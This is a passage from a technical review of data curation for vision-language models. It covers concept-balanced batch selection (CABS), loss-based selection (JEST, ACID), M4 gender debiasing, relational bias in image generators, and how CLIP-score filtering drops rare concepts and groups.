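2. Score every pair from the list of concepts in its image.
3. Train on the 4,096 pairs with the best scores and pass over the rest for now.

The share passed over is the filter ratio, here 0.8. If every pair had the same score, this would be uniform sampling.

The version for classification, CABS-DM (diversity maximisation), picks images one at a time. Before each pick it computes a gain for every remaining image i:

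$$h(i)=\frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{c\in C_i}\begin{cases}\dfrac{t_c-n_c}{t_c}+\dfrac{1}{F_c} & \text{if } n_c<t_c\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } n_c\ge t_c\end{cases}$$

C_i is the set of concepts in the image, and F_c is how often concept c occurs in the super-batch. n_c is how often c occurs in the images picked so far, and t_c is the target, the most times c should occur in the batch, which Ghosh and colleagues set to 40. The first term falls from 1 to 0 as n_c rises to t_c. The second term favors rare concepts. It is 1 for a concept that occurs once in the super-batch and close to 0 for a common one such as "man". Dividing by the number of concepts averages the result over the concepts in the image.

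When a concept reaches its target, the program also rules out all remaining images that contain it. The rarity bonus therefore helps images with rare concepts enter the batch before their common concepts reach their targets. For example, a photo of a man with an ocarina has to be chosen before 40 other photos of men. Its gain of about 1.5 puts it ahead of photos of common things, which start at about 1.

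### Two picks from five images

Suppose the super-batch has five images, the batch has room for two of them, and the target for every concept is 2. "Dog" occurs three times, "person" four times and "ocarina" once.

| Image | Concepts | Gain before first pick | Gain before second pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | 1.33 | **1.33** |
| B | dog, person | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| C | dog, person | 1.29 | 1.04 |
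| D | person | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| E | ocarina, person | **1.63** | already in the batch |

At the start the batch is empty, so the first term is 1 for every concept. Adding the bonuses gives 1 + 1/3 for "dog", 1 + 1/4 for "person" and 1 + 1 for "ocarina". Image E scores (2 + 1.25)/2 = 1.63 and goes in first. The batch now has one person, so the value of "person" drops to 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, while "dog" stays at 1.33. Image A goes in second, and the batch then contains each of the three concepts once.

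Image A scores higher than B although both show a dog, because averaging lowers B's score for including a concept that the batch already has. The formula thus tends to favour images with few objects. The pseudocode that Ghosh and colleagues published alongside it does not. It sums (t_c − n_c)/F_c over the concepts, without averaging or a separate bonus. In the example it also picks E first, but then ranks B or C (0.92) above A (0.67). The two versions treat rare concepts similarly but score crowded scenes differently, and it is unclear which of them produced the published results.

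A random batch of 4,096 image-text pairs contained 1,945 distinct concepts, while a CABS-DM batch contained 3,234. The most common concepts in the CABS-DM batch occurred about equally often.

CABS-DM can show a rare image at most five times as often as uniform sampling does. To train on 128 million samples, it draws 640 million pairs, which takes five passes through DataConcept. A pair that it keeps on every pass appears five times in training instead of once. Two kinds of snake that are each in one pair per million would then appear in the same batch 25 times as often, but still only about 13 times in the whole run of 31,250 batches.

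Selection is probably less consistent than this in practice. Ghosh and colleagues describe the procedure as deterministic, but when they repeated it on the same super-batch with different random seeds, the resulting batches overlapped by only about 36%, compared with 20% expected by chance. They take this as a sign of healthy variety. It may also mean that many images have tied gains, so the formula determines fewer of the choices than it appears to.

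### Images with the most objects

Retrieval needs a different kind of batch from classification. Ghosh and colleagues ran their labelling procedure on 4,096 images from ImageNet and 4,096 from COCO, and found that the ImageNet images tend to show one object and the COCO images several. A classifier has to tell many single objects apart, so it benefits from batches with many different concepts. A retrieval model has to match "a man and a dog beside a red car" with the right street scene. If only one image in the batch contains a car, the model can match the caption using the word "car" alone, without learning to use the rest.

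The retrieval version, CABS-FM (frequency maximisation), scores an image by the number of concepts in it:

$$h(i)=|C_i|$$

CABS-FM sorts the super-batch by the number of concepts in each image and keeps the top fifth. The typical image in DataConcept has three labelled objects, so this changes the batch considerably. In the example above, B, C and E would tie at two concepts each, and the ocarina would give E no advantage. CABS-FM therefore doesn't balance concepts, and it probably makes some common ones more common, since crowded photos are full of people, chairs and walls.

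### Results after 128 million samples

Ghosh and colleagues trained four models of different sizes with each method, always for 128 million samples. The retrieval column is Recall@1, averaged over COCO and Flickr30k. All the figures are percentages, with uniform sampling first:

| Model | ImageNet, CABS-DM | Let It Wag!, CABS-DM | Retrieval, CABS-FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-S/16 | 16.9 to 24.6 | 6.1 to 8.3 | 13.5 to 17.6 |
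| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 17.3 to 21.9 | 5.1 to 7.5 | 12.9 to 16.4 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 17.2 to 24.1 | 5.2 to 7.0 | 15.0 to 18.1 |
| SigLIP SO400M | 15.5 to 22.6 | 4.7 to 6.2 | 11.2 to 13.6 |

The gains are consistent across models, and random variation between training runs doesn't explain them. Three ViT-B/32 runs with different random seeds gave ImageNet scores within a few hundredths of a point of each other. For that model, CABS-DM did better than uniform sampling on 23 of 26 classification tests, but the average gain was 2.5 points, compared with 4.6 on ImageNet.

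The published tables report CABS-DM's scores only on classification and CABS-FM's only on retrieval, so they don't show whether either does worse on the other task. A LLaVA chatbot scored higher on COCO captioning with a CABS-DM encoder than with one trained on uniformly sampled batches (13.5 against 11.2 for word overlap). This one result suggests that choosing batches for variety doesn't make an encoder worse at handling busy scenes.

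Some of the improvement may come from better pairs rather than better balance. Some images, such as an advert that is mostly text, have no labelled objects, and neither version of CABS favours them. Ghosh and colleagues' results with different filter ratios also fit this explanation. ImageNet accuracy stayed between about 21% and 22% for ratios from 0.5 to 0.9. At 0.5, a rare pair can appear at most twice as often as under uniform sampling, yet that ratio already gave most of the gain.

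The second result comes from a test on cleaner data. Ghosh and colleagues used an existing CLIP model to keep the 30% of DataConcept whose captions fit their images best, about 38 million pairs, and lowered the filter ratio to 0.5 to limit repetition:

| Training data, ViT-B/32 | ImageNet, uniform | ImageNet, CABS-DM | Let It Wag!, uniform | Let It Wag!, CABS-DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 128 million pairs | 17.3% | 21.9% | 5.1% | 7.5% |
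| best-matching 38 million | 27.3% | 30.1% | 10.7% | 12.7% |

Filtering for quality without any balancing added 10 points on ImageNet, more than twice the 4.6 points that CABS-DM added to the raw pool. It also helped the rare concepts more. Balancing the filtered data added another 2.8 points on ImageNet. This gain could be smaller than the one on the raw pool partly because the filter ratio was lower, though the test of different ratios suggests that the ratio matters little.

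### Batches against a fixed subset

MetaCLIP's cap is also meant to even out concepts, so Ghosh and colleagues adapted it into an offline baseline. They kept its sampling rule but counted objects detected in the images, and they replaced MetaCLIP's word list with DataConcept's vocabulary. A threshold of 70,000 per concept left 25.6 million pairs. They trained on this subset for five epochs because CABS-DM can repeat a pair at most five times.

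The next table also includes two older methods that choose batches online, GRIT-VLP (2022) and MAFA (2024). All the rows are for CLIP ViT-B/32:

| Method | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Average over classification tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform sampling | 17.3% | 5.1% | 28.2% |
| MetaCLIP-style subset | 18.2% | 5.3% | 26.9% |
| GRIT-VLP | 17.6% | 6.3% | 27.5% |
| MAFA | 17.0% | 5.6% | 27.9% |
| CABS-DM | 21.9% | 7.5% | 30.7% |

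The fixed subset was only slightly better than uniform sampling on ImageNet and worse on average. With MetaCLIP's original threshold of 20,000, only 14 million pairs remained and ImageNet accuracy fell to 15.1%. The 25.6-million-pair subset hurt retrieval more, lowering Flickr30k recall from 16.2% to 11.6%.

This comparison doesn't fairly test MetaCLIP as its developers use it. They start from a pool more than ten times as large as DataConcept, where a cap can discard most of the data and still leave plenty. On DataConcept, a cap that noticeably flattens the concept distribution leaves very little to learn from. The result supports the narrower claim that choosing batches online beats a fixed subset when the pool is small.

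Fresh selection probably explains only part of the 3.7-point gap. CABS-DM can use a different 40 photos of dogs in every batch, while the subset repeats the same ones, but in DynamiCS, the cluster-sampling method, fresh selection added only 1.2 points on ImageNet. The rest may come from the composition of the batch. MetaCLIP's rule keeps a common concept in any image that also shows something rare, whereas CABS-DM stops adding a concept once it reaches its target.

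### Batches of look-alikes

GRIT-VLP and MAFA instead put image-text pairs with similar embeddings in the same batch, so the model has to distinguish the correct match from similar wrong ones, called hard negatives. GRIT-VLP measures similarity with the model being trained, while MAFA uses a model trained beforehand. In principle, this should help with rare concepts, which almost never share a batch with similar concepts under uniform sampling.

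Both methods brought small gains. GRIT-VLP raised accuracy on Let It Wag! by 1.2 points, half as much as CABS-DM, and neither method improved ImageNet accuracy or retrieval much. With SigLIP models, they were slightly better than uniform sampling on average but much worse than CABS.

Hard negatives may still be useful. MAFA's developers had used a stronger model to produce the embeddings, but Ghosh and colleagues replaced it with one trained on only 128 million samples to keep the training budgets equal. That model recognises 17% of ImageNet photos, so its embeddings are unlikely to show which snakes look like a night snake. The comparison shows that similarity from a weak model is a poor guide, but it doesn't test how well similarity from a good model would work.

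### Selecting by loss

Google has developed online selection that needs no concept labels. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, present JEST, which scores pairs by "learnability":

$$s(\mathcal{B})=\ell(\mathcal{B}\mid\text{model in training})-\ell(\mathcal{B}\mid\text{reference model})$$

Here ℓ is the contrastive loss on a batch B, and the reference model was trained on a small, carefully filtered dataset. The score is high when the model in training has a high loss on pairs where the reference model has a low loss. If the losses on a pair are 3.0 for the model in training and 0.5 for the reference model, the score is 2.5 and the pair is worth learning. If a caption is nonsense, both losses might be 4.0, and the score is 0. Because the loss of a pair depends on the rest of the batch, JEST fills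 the batch in 16 rounds and rescores the candidates after each one.

With 80% of the pairs filtered out, JEST needed 1 billion samples to reach the score that uniform sampling reached after 3 billion. But scoring the pairs raised the compute per step to 2.3 times the usual amount, even with the reference model's results stored in advance, so JEST still used about three-quarters as much compute as the full uniform run. A variant that scores the images at low resolution and does part of its training at low resolution cut the overhead to about 10%.

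What counts as learnable depends on the reference model, and that could hurt rare concepts. If the reference model has never learned a rare bird, its loss on an image-text pair showing that bird is about as high as that of the model being trained, and the pair scores no better than one with a nonsense caption. CABS-DM would pick the same pair because of its label. Evans and colleagues point out that their method steers training towards data that resembles the reference model's own, which helps if that data covers the concepts one cares about.

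A successor, ACID, uses a reference model larger than the one in training. Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models*, show why this can work, although earlier studies had found little benefit from larger reference models. If the program picks pairs in proportion to the probability p that the reference model gives to the true caption, the average loss becomes a sum of terms −p log q, where q is the probability that the small model gives to the same caption. The loss in knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, has the same form, so choosing the data this way partly trains the small model to imitate the reference model.

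Nobody yet knows whether JEST or ACID beats CABS. Ghosh and colleagues left both out of their comparison because neither has a public implementation. They have released DataConcept and four of their models, so other researchers can check the CABS results.

### Longer training and repeated images

Ghosh and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/32 for 1.28 billion samples, ten times as long, on the same 128 million pairs. Early in the run, uniform sampling needed 3.2 times as many steps to reach CABS-DM's ImageNet accuracy and twice as many to reach CABS-FM's retrieval score.

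The 3.2-fold saving looks high next to their shorter runs. In a separate experiment, Ghosh and colleagues trained a model on 128 million samples with uniform sampling, then on 128 million more. It reached 23.7% on ImageNet, above the 21.9% that CABS-DM reached with half the samples, which implies a saving of less than twofold. The estimates probably differ because the learning rate falls gradually over a run, and models improve a good deal near the end as it drops. A model scored early in a long run therefore does worse than one whose training was planned to stop there, so a ratio based on such scores may not hold for finished models. The 3.2 figure also covers only training steps. It excludes the work of labelling 128 million images, which later runs can share, and the time that selection takes, which grows with the filter ratio.

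CABS also helps when introduced partway through training. When CABS-DM selected the second 128 million samples, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 8.9% on Let It Wag! and to 27.8% on ImageNet.

CABS-DM's lead over uniform sampling shrank somewhat during the long run. By the end, uniform sampling had shown every pair 10 times, while CABS-DM could have shown some pairs as many as 50 times. For comparison, OpenAI trained CLIP for 32 passes over 400 million pairs. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the lead shrank because so few images were repeated so many times. A concept with 20 photos gets 200 appearances under uniform sampling and up to 1,000 under CABS-DM, all from the same 20 photos.

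Yet the fivefold limit may also be too low for rare concepts. DynamiCS has no such limit and can show an image from a small cluster dozens of times as often as one from a large cluster. In runs of similar length on filtered data, DynamiCS added 6.8 points on Let It Wag!, while CABS-DM added 2.0. The models and filters differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that rare concepts can benefit from far more repetition than CABS allows, at least in short runs.

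All of these scores are very low. The SO400M model reached 15.5% on ImageNet with uniform sampling, less than models a fraction of its size, while Google's model of the same design scores 83.4% after much longer training on private data. After 128 million samples from the unfiltered pool, even the CABS-DM models misclassify more than 90% of Let It Wag! images. This early in training, almost any improvement in the data shows up quickly, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried runs as large as those of current leading models. MetaCLIP's cap still added 4.7 points after 12.8 billion samples, so gains from balancing can last. It is unknown whether choosing every batch would add anything beyond a good cap at that scale. Repetition would be less of a problem there, since 12.8 billion samples drawn from DataComp's full pool would show no pair more than about five times, but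 someone would first have to label a hundred times as many images.

The quality of those labels matters more for CABS-DM than for most methods, because the rarity bonus favors any image with an unusual label, even a wrong one. In one example from Ghosh and colleagues, a photo of a small animal in a glass jar on a kitchen counter has "silky pocket mouse", a wild rodent of the American Southwest, among its labels. If that label is wrong, the photo is still included in the batch as an image of a rare species.

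## Balancing combinations of concepts

Capping captions, resampling clusters and choosing batches all change how often a concept appears, but they do not control which other concepts appear with it. Take a made-up corpus of 1,000 photos:

| | sink | no sink |
|---|---|---|
| toothbrush | 500 | 0 |
| no toothbrush | 0 | 500 |

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 photos, of which 500 show both a toothbrush and a sink and 500 show neither. Each object appears in half of the photos, so a method that balances single concepts would change nothing. Yet a model could learn to recognise toothbrushes by detecting only sinks, and it would never be wrong on this corpus. If 250 photos showed both objects, 250 only a toothbrush, 250 only a sink and 250 neither, each object would be just as common as before, but a sink would no longer help to predict a toothbrush.

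Balancing combinations means making the cell counts more even. Sampling alone cannot do this here, because two of the cells are empty and sampling can only reuse existing photos. Some methods reweight the combinations already in a corpus, while others create the missing ones.

### Seventy-five million pairs

The DataConcept vocabulary of Ghosh and colleagues has 12,253 concepts, which form about 75 million possible pairs and about 307 billion possible groups of three.

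The typical DataConcept image shows about three concepts, which form three pairs. Across 128 million images, that makes about 384 million pair appearances, or about five for each possible pair if they were spread evenly, but they are far from even. A concept with the median count of 489 boxes appears in at most 489 images, so two such concepts would share 489 × 489 / 128,000,000, or about 0.002, images by chance. Most pairs of rare concepts will have no images, even if concepts are paired at random. Researchers who balance combinations therefore start with a short list of pairs that matter for a particular reason.

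### Gender and the words in captions

Researchers have studied gender more than any other attribute. If most photos captioned "nurse" show women, a model may learn to associate the word with women and repeat that association in search results and generated images.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured such pairings across all 376 million of the dataset's images that they could still download. A person detector found 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to classify. The team labelled each person's perceived gender and race or ethnicity with classifiers trained on examples where three vision-language models had agreed. The labels describe appearance, not identity, and the gender labels are binary. The gender labels are more reliable than the race labels, and human annotators also often disagreed about race.

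Images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words showed men 57% more often than expected from their share of the dataset. They showed people perceived as Black 51% more often and people perceived as Middle Eastern about three times as often. White and East Asian people appeared 22% less often than expected.

The researchers then tested how well gender imbalance in the data predicts bias in models. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they took the captions containing the word whose images showed only men or only women, and computed the share with women. They measured CLIP's bias by comparing the word's average similarity to photos of women and to photos of men. A linear fit on the share with women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on the test photos. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it explained 63% to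 64% of the variation in how often the generated images showed women.

This is stronger evidence than most correlations between accuracy and concept frequency, because each word is a separate point rather than part of a binned average. It still does not show that changing the pairings would change the model. The pairings that might matter most are also the hardest to measure, because the data had too few photos of non-white people with the chosen words for a clear result on race.

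### How M4 weights the data

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, changed the pairings and trained new models. Their method, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), gives each image-text pair a weight q that must satisfy two kinds of constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\big]=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r\big]=0$$

Here s_k is 1 if the pair has attribute k, such as "man", and 0 otherwise, π_k is the target share for that attribute, and y_r is 1 if the pair has label r, such as "pilot". The left equation, the first-order constraint, requires the attribute to have its target share of the weighted data. The right equation, the second-order constraint, requires the attribute to have the same share among the pairs with label r. In practice, M4 allows a small tolerance on both.

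Suppose a corpus has 1,000 photos of one person each, 600 of men and 400 of women, and the target is 50% each. If 90 of the men and 10 of the women are pilots, these weights satisfy both constraints and keep as many photos as possible:

| Group | Photos | Weight | Photos kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| male pilots | 90 | 0.11 | 10 |
| female pilots | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| other men | 510 | 0.76 | 390 |
| other women | 390 | 1 | 390 |

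Men now make up half of the photos and half of the pilots. But pilots have fallen from 10% of the corpus to 2.5%, because there were only ten female pilots to match with men.

With many overlapping attributes and labels, nobody can fill in such a table by hand. M4 instead looks for weights that stay close to a chosen average η while breaking the constraints as little as possible:

$$\min_{q}\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[u\,(q-\eta)^2\big]+V\cdot(\text{total violation})$$

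The number u is larger for pairs worth protecting, for example because of their quality, and V sets how strictly M4 enforces the constraints. The algorithm reads the pairs one at a time and maintains a penalty for every constraint. If too many male pilots have passed through, the penalty on them rises and the next one gets a lower weight:

$$q=\eta-\frac{v\cdot a+\mu}{u},\quad\text{limited to the range from 0 to }Q$$

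Here a describes how the pair affects each constraint, v contains the penalties, μ keeps the average weight at η, and Q is the largest weight allowed. For m attributes and c labels, v has 2m(c + 1) entries, regardless of corpus size. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches the best solution. They used each weight as the probability of keeping a pair and set η to 0.9, the highest rate at which they could satisfy the constraints, so M4 discarded about 10% of the data.

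They found the attributes and occupations by running an image classifier and searching the captions, since each method can miss what the other finds. In one photo, the classifier recognises an archer as a woman, while the caption mentions only a bow and arrow.

Balancing gender against "pilot" can still leave an indirect link between the two. If cockpits look like machinery, and machinery appears mostly with men elsewhere in the corpus, the model may still link pilots with men. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore made another version of the data in which M4 also balanced gender against about 40 proxies, objects such as "briefcase", "tools" and "microscope" that might connect gender to an occupation. They got the list from a language model.

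### Effects on bias

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models, mostly CLIP models on 1 billion samples from Google's WebLI data. To test for a default gender, they had each model choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 random ImageNet photos, few of which show people. Balancing brought the average preference closer to zero, and adding proxies helped most in models that had large embeddings and were trained for a long time.

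The proxies had the opposite effect on links between gender and occupation. Balancing gender and occupation alone weakened these links in photos of men and women, but adding proxies made the results worse. The researchers suggest that the extra constraints compete with the original ones when M4 cannot satisfy them all. They also warn that an incomplete list of proxies can in principle strengthen an indirect link.

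A model's default gender depended mainly on the data used last in training, even if that was only the final 10%. Its associations between gender and occupation changed gradually with the time spent on balanced data, whether early or late in training. A short final stage on balanced data can therefore correct how often a model defaults to male, but correcting its gender associations with occupations such as nursing takes balanced data from the start. Balancing did not significantly change how well the models distinguished men from women.

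### Effects on recognition and retrieval

M4 raised classification accuracy on average and lowered retrieval scores, mostly because it removed images of people rather than because it balanced pairings. It removed about a quarter of the images labelled "adult". ImageNet has few people, while about 40% of COCO images have captions that mention them. When the researchers dropped images of people at random, without balancing anything, classification rose and retrieval fell in the same way.

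Replacing words such as "female" and "gentlemen" with neutral ones kept those images in the training set and largely avoided the side effect. But it also removes gender from the captions, so it would be a poor choice for a model that needs to distinguish mothers from fathers.

Balancing did not lower retrieval scores in a later experiment, in which the researchers removed poorly matched image-caption pairs and then trained SigLIP models on 10 billion samples. The last three rows below show the largest gender gap for any occupation. For each occupation, such as nurse, the model chose between a photo of a man and a photo of a woman. A gap of 30 points means it chose one gender 65% of the time.

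| Measure | Unbalanced | M4 with proxies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| COCO, finding the caption (Recall@5) | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| COCO, finding the image (Recall@5) | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| Gender gap, FairFace photos | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Gender gap, UTKFace photos | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Gender gap, MIAP photos | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues credit the better data and the better model for removing the penalty. The experiment changed the loss, the filter and the amount of training together, so it can't show which of them was responsible. The quality gains are also small. It is safer to conclude that removing 10% of the data through balancing need not reduce quality, and that the worst occupation still has a large gender gap afterwards. Even if the pairings in LAION-400M explain most of the variation in bias between words, balancing a limited list of them removes only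 part of the bias.

### Cells, where the combinations fit in a list

Fluorescence microscopy images are much easier to balance than web photos because each has two labels from limited lists. One names the structure that the dye lights up, such as the nucleus, and the other names the cell line, a lab-grown population of cells such as HeLa. The training data of *MicroCLIP* contains 2.5 million images and 2,032 combinations of the two labels, but just 123 combinations account for over 99% of the images. The other 1,909 have fewer than 100 images each and 15,384 in total.

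The developers first raised every combination with fewer than 100 images to 100 by adding rotated and mirrored copies. They then applied MetaCLIP's cap to the combinations, with a threshold of 5,000 images.

| Test images | No balancing | Threshold of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| familiar combinations | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| new combinations of familiar structures and cell lines | 66.6% | 67.7% |
| new cell lines | 26.6% | 34.1% |
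| new structure labels | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| images from another source | 30.1% | 36.5% |

Balancing helped most with cell lines the model had never seen and images from another source. It barely helped with new combinations of cell line and structure, where one would expect the largest gain. With thresholds of 20,000 and 50,000, the model scored slightly lower on that test than it did without balancing. In a separate comparison, adding the balancing step lowered the score from 66.4% to 65.0%. The model may already have seen each structure in enough cell lines to learn it separately from the cell line.

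Caption retrieval rose from 32% to 62% in the same experiment, but balancing is probably not the main reason. Another run in the paper, with different balancing settings and no general web photos, reached 60%.

### Who chases whom

Counting which objects appear together does not capture the role each one plays. For example, "cat" and "mouse" may be balanced against everything else in a corpus that has many photos of cats chasing mice but none of mice chasing cats. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) found that the more often a relation such as "astronaut riding horse" appeared in Stable Diffusion 2.1's training data, the better the model drew it and the worse it drew the reverse.

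Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, proposed two measures of this skew. Completeness is the share of concepts that appear at least once in each position, such as left and right. Balance uses entropy to measure how evenly each concept is split between the positions. It is 1 for an even split and 0 if the concept is always in the same position. A mug that is on the left in nine photos out of ten has a balance of 0.47.

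Generators trained from scratch to draw one icon above another were tested on pairs of icons they had never seen together. When many icons appeared only on top or only at the bottom in training, the models never reached full accuracy. When every icon appeared equally often in both places, the models reached full accuracy for every vocabulary size from 30 to 90 icons. These balanced training sets covered fewer of the possible pairs than some sets on which the models failed.

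In photos of 15 household objects side by side, when every object appeared on both sides, accuracy rose from 10% to 49% as balance rose from 0.73 to 1. Sets in which some objects appeared on only one side scored 19% to 26%, better than the least balanced set with every object on both sides, so the benefit of having every object on both sides is less clear here. The whole collection had only 308 photos.

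Malakouti and Kovashka found a way to apply this to a pretrained generator. In Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, they observed that models which fail at "mouse chasing cat" can draw "mouse chasing boy", which is also rare but has no common reverse. They therefore generated images of a mouse chasing other things and of other things chasing a cat, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on them. An automatic scorer then rated each image against the requested prompt and its reverse:

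| Model | Fits the request | Fits the reverse | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 56.6 | 79.7 | 23.1 |
| after fine-tuning | 57.9 | 65.8 | 7.9 |

The bias fell by two-thirds, almost entirely because the images matched the reversed prompt less well; they matched the requested prompt hardly better than before. Still, people preferred the fine-tuned model's images to the original's in 69% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on generated images of the rare relation reduced the bias less, leaving a difference of 14.7. This is weak evidence against adding rare pairs, because the generator often produced the common relation instead.

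*Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) avoided this problem by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion XL on images that people had checked, 80 of dogs chasing cats and 80 of cats chasing dogs. The model then drew a mouse chasing a cat correctly in only 3 of 30 attempts, and the paper concludes that data imbalance is not the core problem. The result supports only the narrower claim that balancing one pair of animals does not teach the relation. Chang and colleagues found that models generalise much better when they learn a relation from many concepts, and this experiment used only two.

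### Building the missing pairs

A counterfactual set contains images and captions that differ in only one detail, such as a dog on a sofa and a cat on the same sofa. Because the sofa appears in both, it cannot help the model tell the two images apart. Generated images can include combinations that people rarely photograph.

In *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023), CLIP models with extra training on generated counterfactual image-text pairs scored about 5 points higher on Flickr30k retrieval than the original CLIP. Part of this gain may come from the extra training itself, since the original CLIP had none. Human annotators judged 27% of the generated pairs to be wrong, but removing them made little difference. *A Visual Leap in CLIP Compositionality Reasoning through Generation of Counterfactual Sets* (2025) builds each scene from separately placed objects and reports larger gains than from bigger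 human-annotated sets, especially on spatial relations.

*Semantic Compositions Enhance Vision-Language Contrastive Learning* (2024) describes CLIP-C, a method that takes less computation than generating images. It joins the central halves of two training images into one picture and combines their captions. Since it picks the second image at random, it combines even objects that rarely appear together as often as chance predicts. Suppose that toothbrushes appear in 0.05% of 400 million pairs and pianos in 0.2%, but only 8 pairs contain both. If a tenth of the training samples were composites, one pass through the data would produce about 80 that combine a toothbrush image with a piano image.

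CLIP-C outperformed standard CLIP, with much larger gains on small datasets than on large ones. However, its composite images, which put two half-photos side by side, do not form a single scene. Fine-tuning on pasted objects has shown that a model can learn to handle artificial images without getting better at natural ones.

### Which combinations to balance

Few of the 75 million possible concept pairs need balancing. In Chang and colleagues' icon experiments, models reliably handled unseen pairs when each icon had appeared equally often in both positions, and MicroCLIP handled unseen combinations about as well without balancing as with it. Ensuring that no concept appears mostly with one other concept is a better target than equal counts for every pair, and it takes at most one check for each of the 12,253 concepts.

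Among ordinary objects, the best candidates for balancing are pairs in which both concepts are common. In DataConcept, 685 concepts have more than 100,000 boxes each, and they form about 234,000 pairs, or 0.3% of all pairs. If each of a concept's boxes were in a different image, each pair would be expected to share at least 78 images by chance, so a count near zero would indicate a real skew. Sampling the few existing images more often, or generating new ones, could correct it. None of these studies has tried this on a general web corpus. For two rare concepts, adding examples of each is likely to help more than adding examples of both together.

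Pairs of a personal attribute and an occupation are worth balancing even when they don't affect accuracy, because the association itself is harmful. There are also few enough of them for M4 to handle. The main precautions are to balance from the start of training, check retrieval as well as classification, and avoid discarding so many photos of people that the model gets worse at describing people.

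## Keeping and adding examples of rare concepts

Resampling can only reuse pairs already in a corpus. Getting more photos of rare concepts means discarding fewer pairs, searching the web for new ones, or generating synthetic ones. Filters are the place to start because most of them discard far more pairs than they keep.

### Filtering by CLIP score

The most common filter, used to build LAION-400M, keeps an image-text pair only if its CLIP score is above a threshold. The CLIP score is the similarity that an existing CLIP model gives to the image and its caption. Gadre and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on the DataComp pool and got the best models by keeping roughly the top-scoring 30% of pairs, a threshold of 0.243 with OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

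They then narrowed the selection by image content. They sorted the image embeddings into 100,000 clusters, found the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training photo, and kept only the pairs in those clusters. DataComp-1B consists of the pairs that pass both tests. These are the results for a ViT-L/14 after 12.8 billion samples seen:

| Selection | Pairs | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
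|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| LAION-2B's rule (English, score above 0.28) | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| top 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| top 30%, and near an ImageNet photo | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 60.8% | 66.3% |

Filtering clearly works on these tests, and the CLIP score is hard to beat. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) selected captions by how informative they are and did no better than the CLIP score. The restriction to ImageNet-like images is more worrying for rare concepts. It added 2.8 points on ImageNet but only 1.3 on average, and it removes any cluster with no ImageNet photo nearby, however good the captions are.

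### Why rare concepts can score low

A pair gets a high CLIP score only if the scoring model has learned to associate the caption's words with that kind of picture. Suppose that correct dog pairs have an average score of 0.28, and that correct wormsnake pairs average 0.22 because the model has barely learned the word. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, a threshold of 0.243 keeps 82% of the dog pairs and 28% of the wormsnake pairs. A pool with 1,000,000 dog pairs and 1,000 wormsnake pairs would shrink to 820,000 and 280. Dog pairs would go from 1,000 times to about 2,900 times as common as wormsnake pairs, even though the captions were equally accurate.

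The figures are invented. A direct test would measure the pass rates of many objects on pairs that people have checked. The closest evidence concerns people and places. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied the 30% filter to 12.8 million DataComp pairs and compared pass rates across groups. English captions passed 48% of the time, which implies about 20% for all other languages together. Among photos with a single face, those that Amazon's face software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already smaller.

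The pattern also held within age groups. Girls outnumbered boys in the pool and older men outnumbered older women, and in both cases the larger group passed more often. But the pattern did not hold for race. Photos that CLIP placed nearest to white reference faces made up two-thirds of the sample, yet they passed less often than those it placed nearest to Black or Latino faces. Group size therefore doesn't reliably predict what a filter removes.

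Hong and colleagues suggest that the filter may be reproducing the mix of OpenAI's own training data, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. They also suggest that some groups may appear more often on websites with carefully written alt-text. Stock photo sites, for example, had by far the highest pass rate of any category. A low pass rate can mean the model hasn't learned a concept or the captions are poor, and the audit can't distinguish between the two.

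Standard tests can hide the harm done by dropping non-English captions. Without these captions, a model loses the ability to recognize many landmarks, and Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) found in *No Filter* that it also gets worse at recognizing household objects in poorer homes. The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest households in their test was 32.5 points with English pairs only and 27.4 with translated pairs from all languages. Yet the English-only model scored 2 points higher on ImageNet. The trade-off remained after they applied a quality filter trained on worldwide data.

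A strict filter may do less harm if it is applied only late in training rather than throughout. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on all languages and switched to English pairs for the last sixth of training. It matched the English-only model on ImageNet (70.3%) and kept about a third of the gain on landmarks that came from training on all languages.

### Filters that learn what to keep

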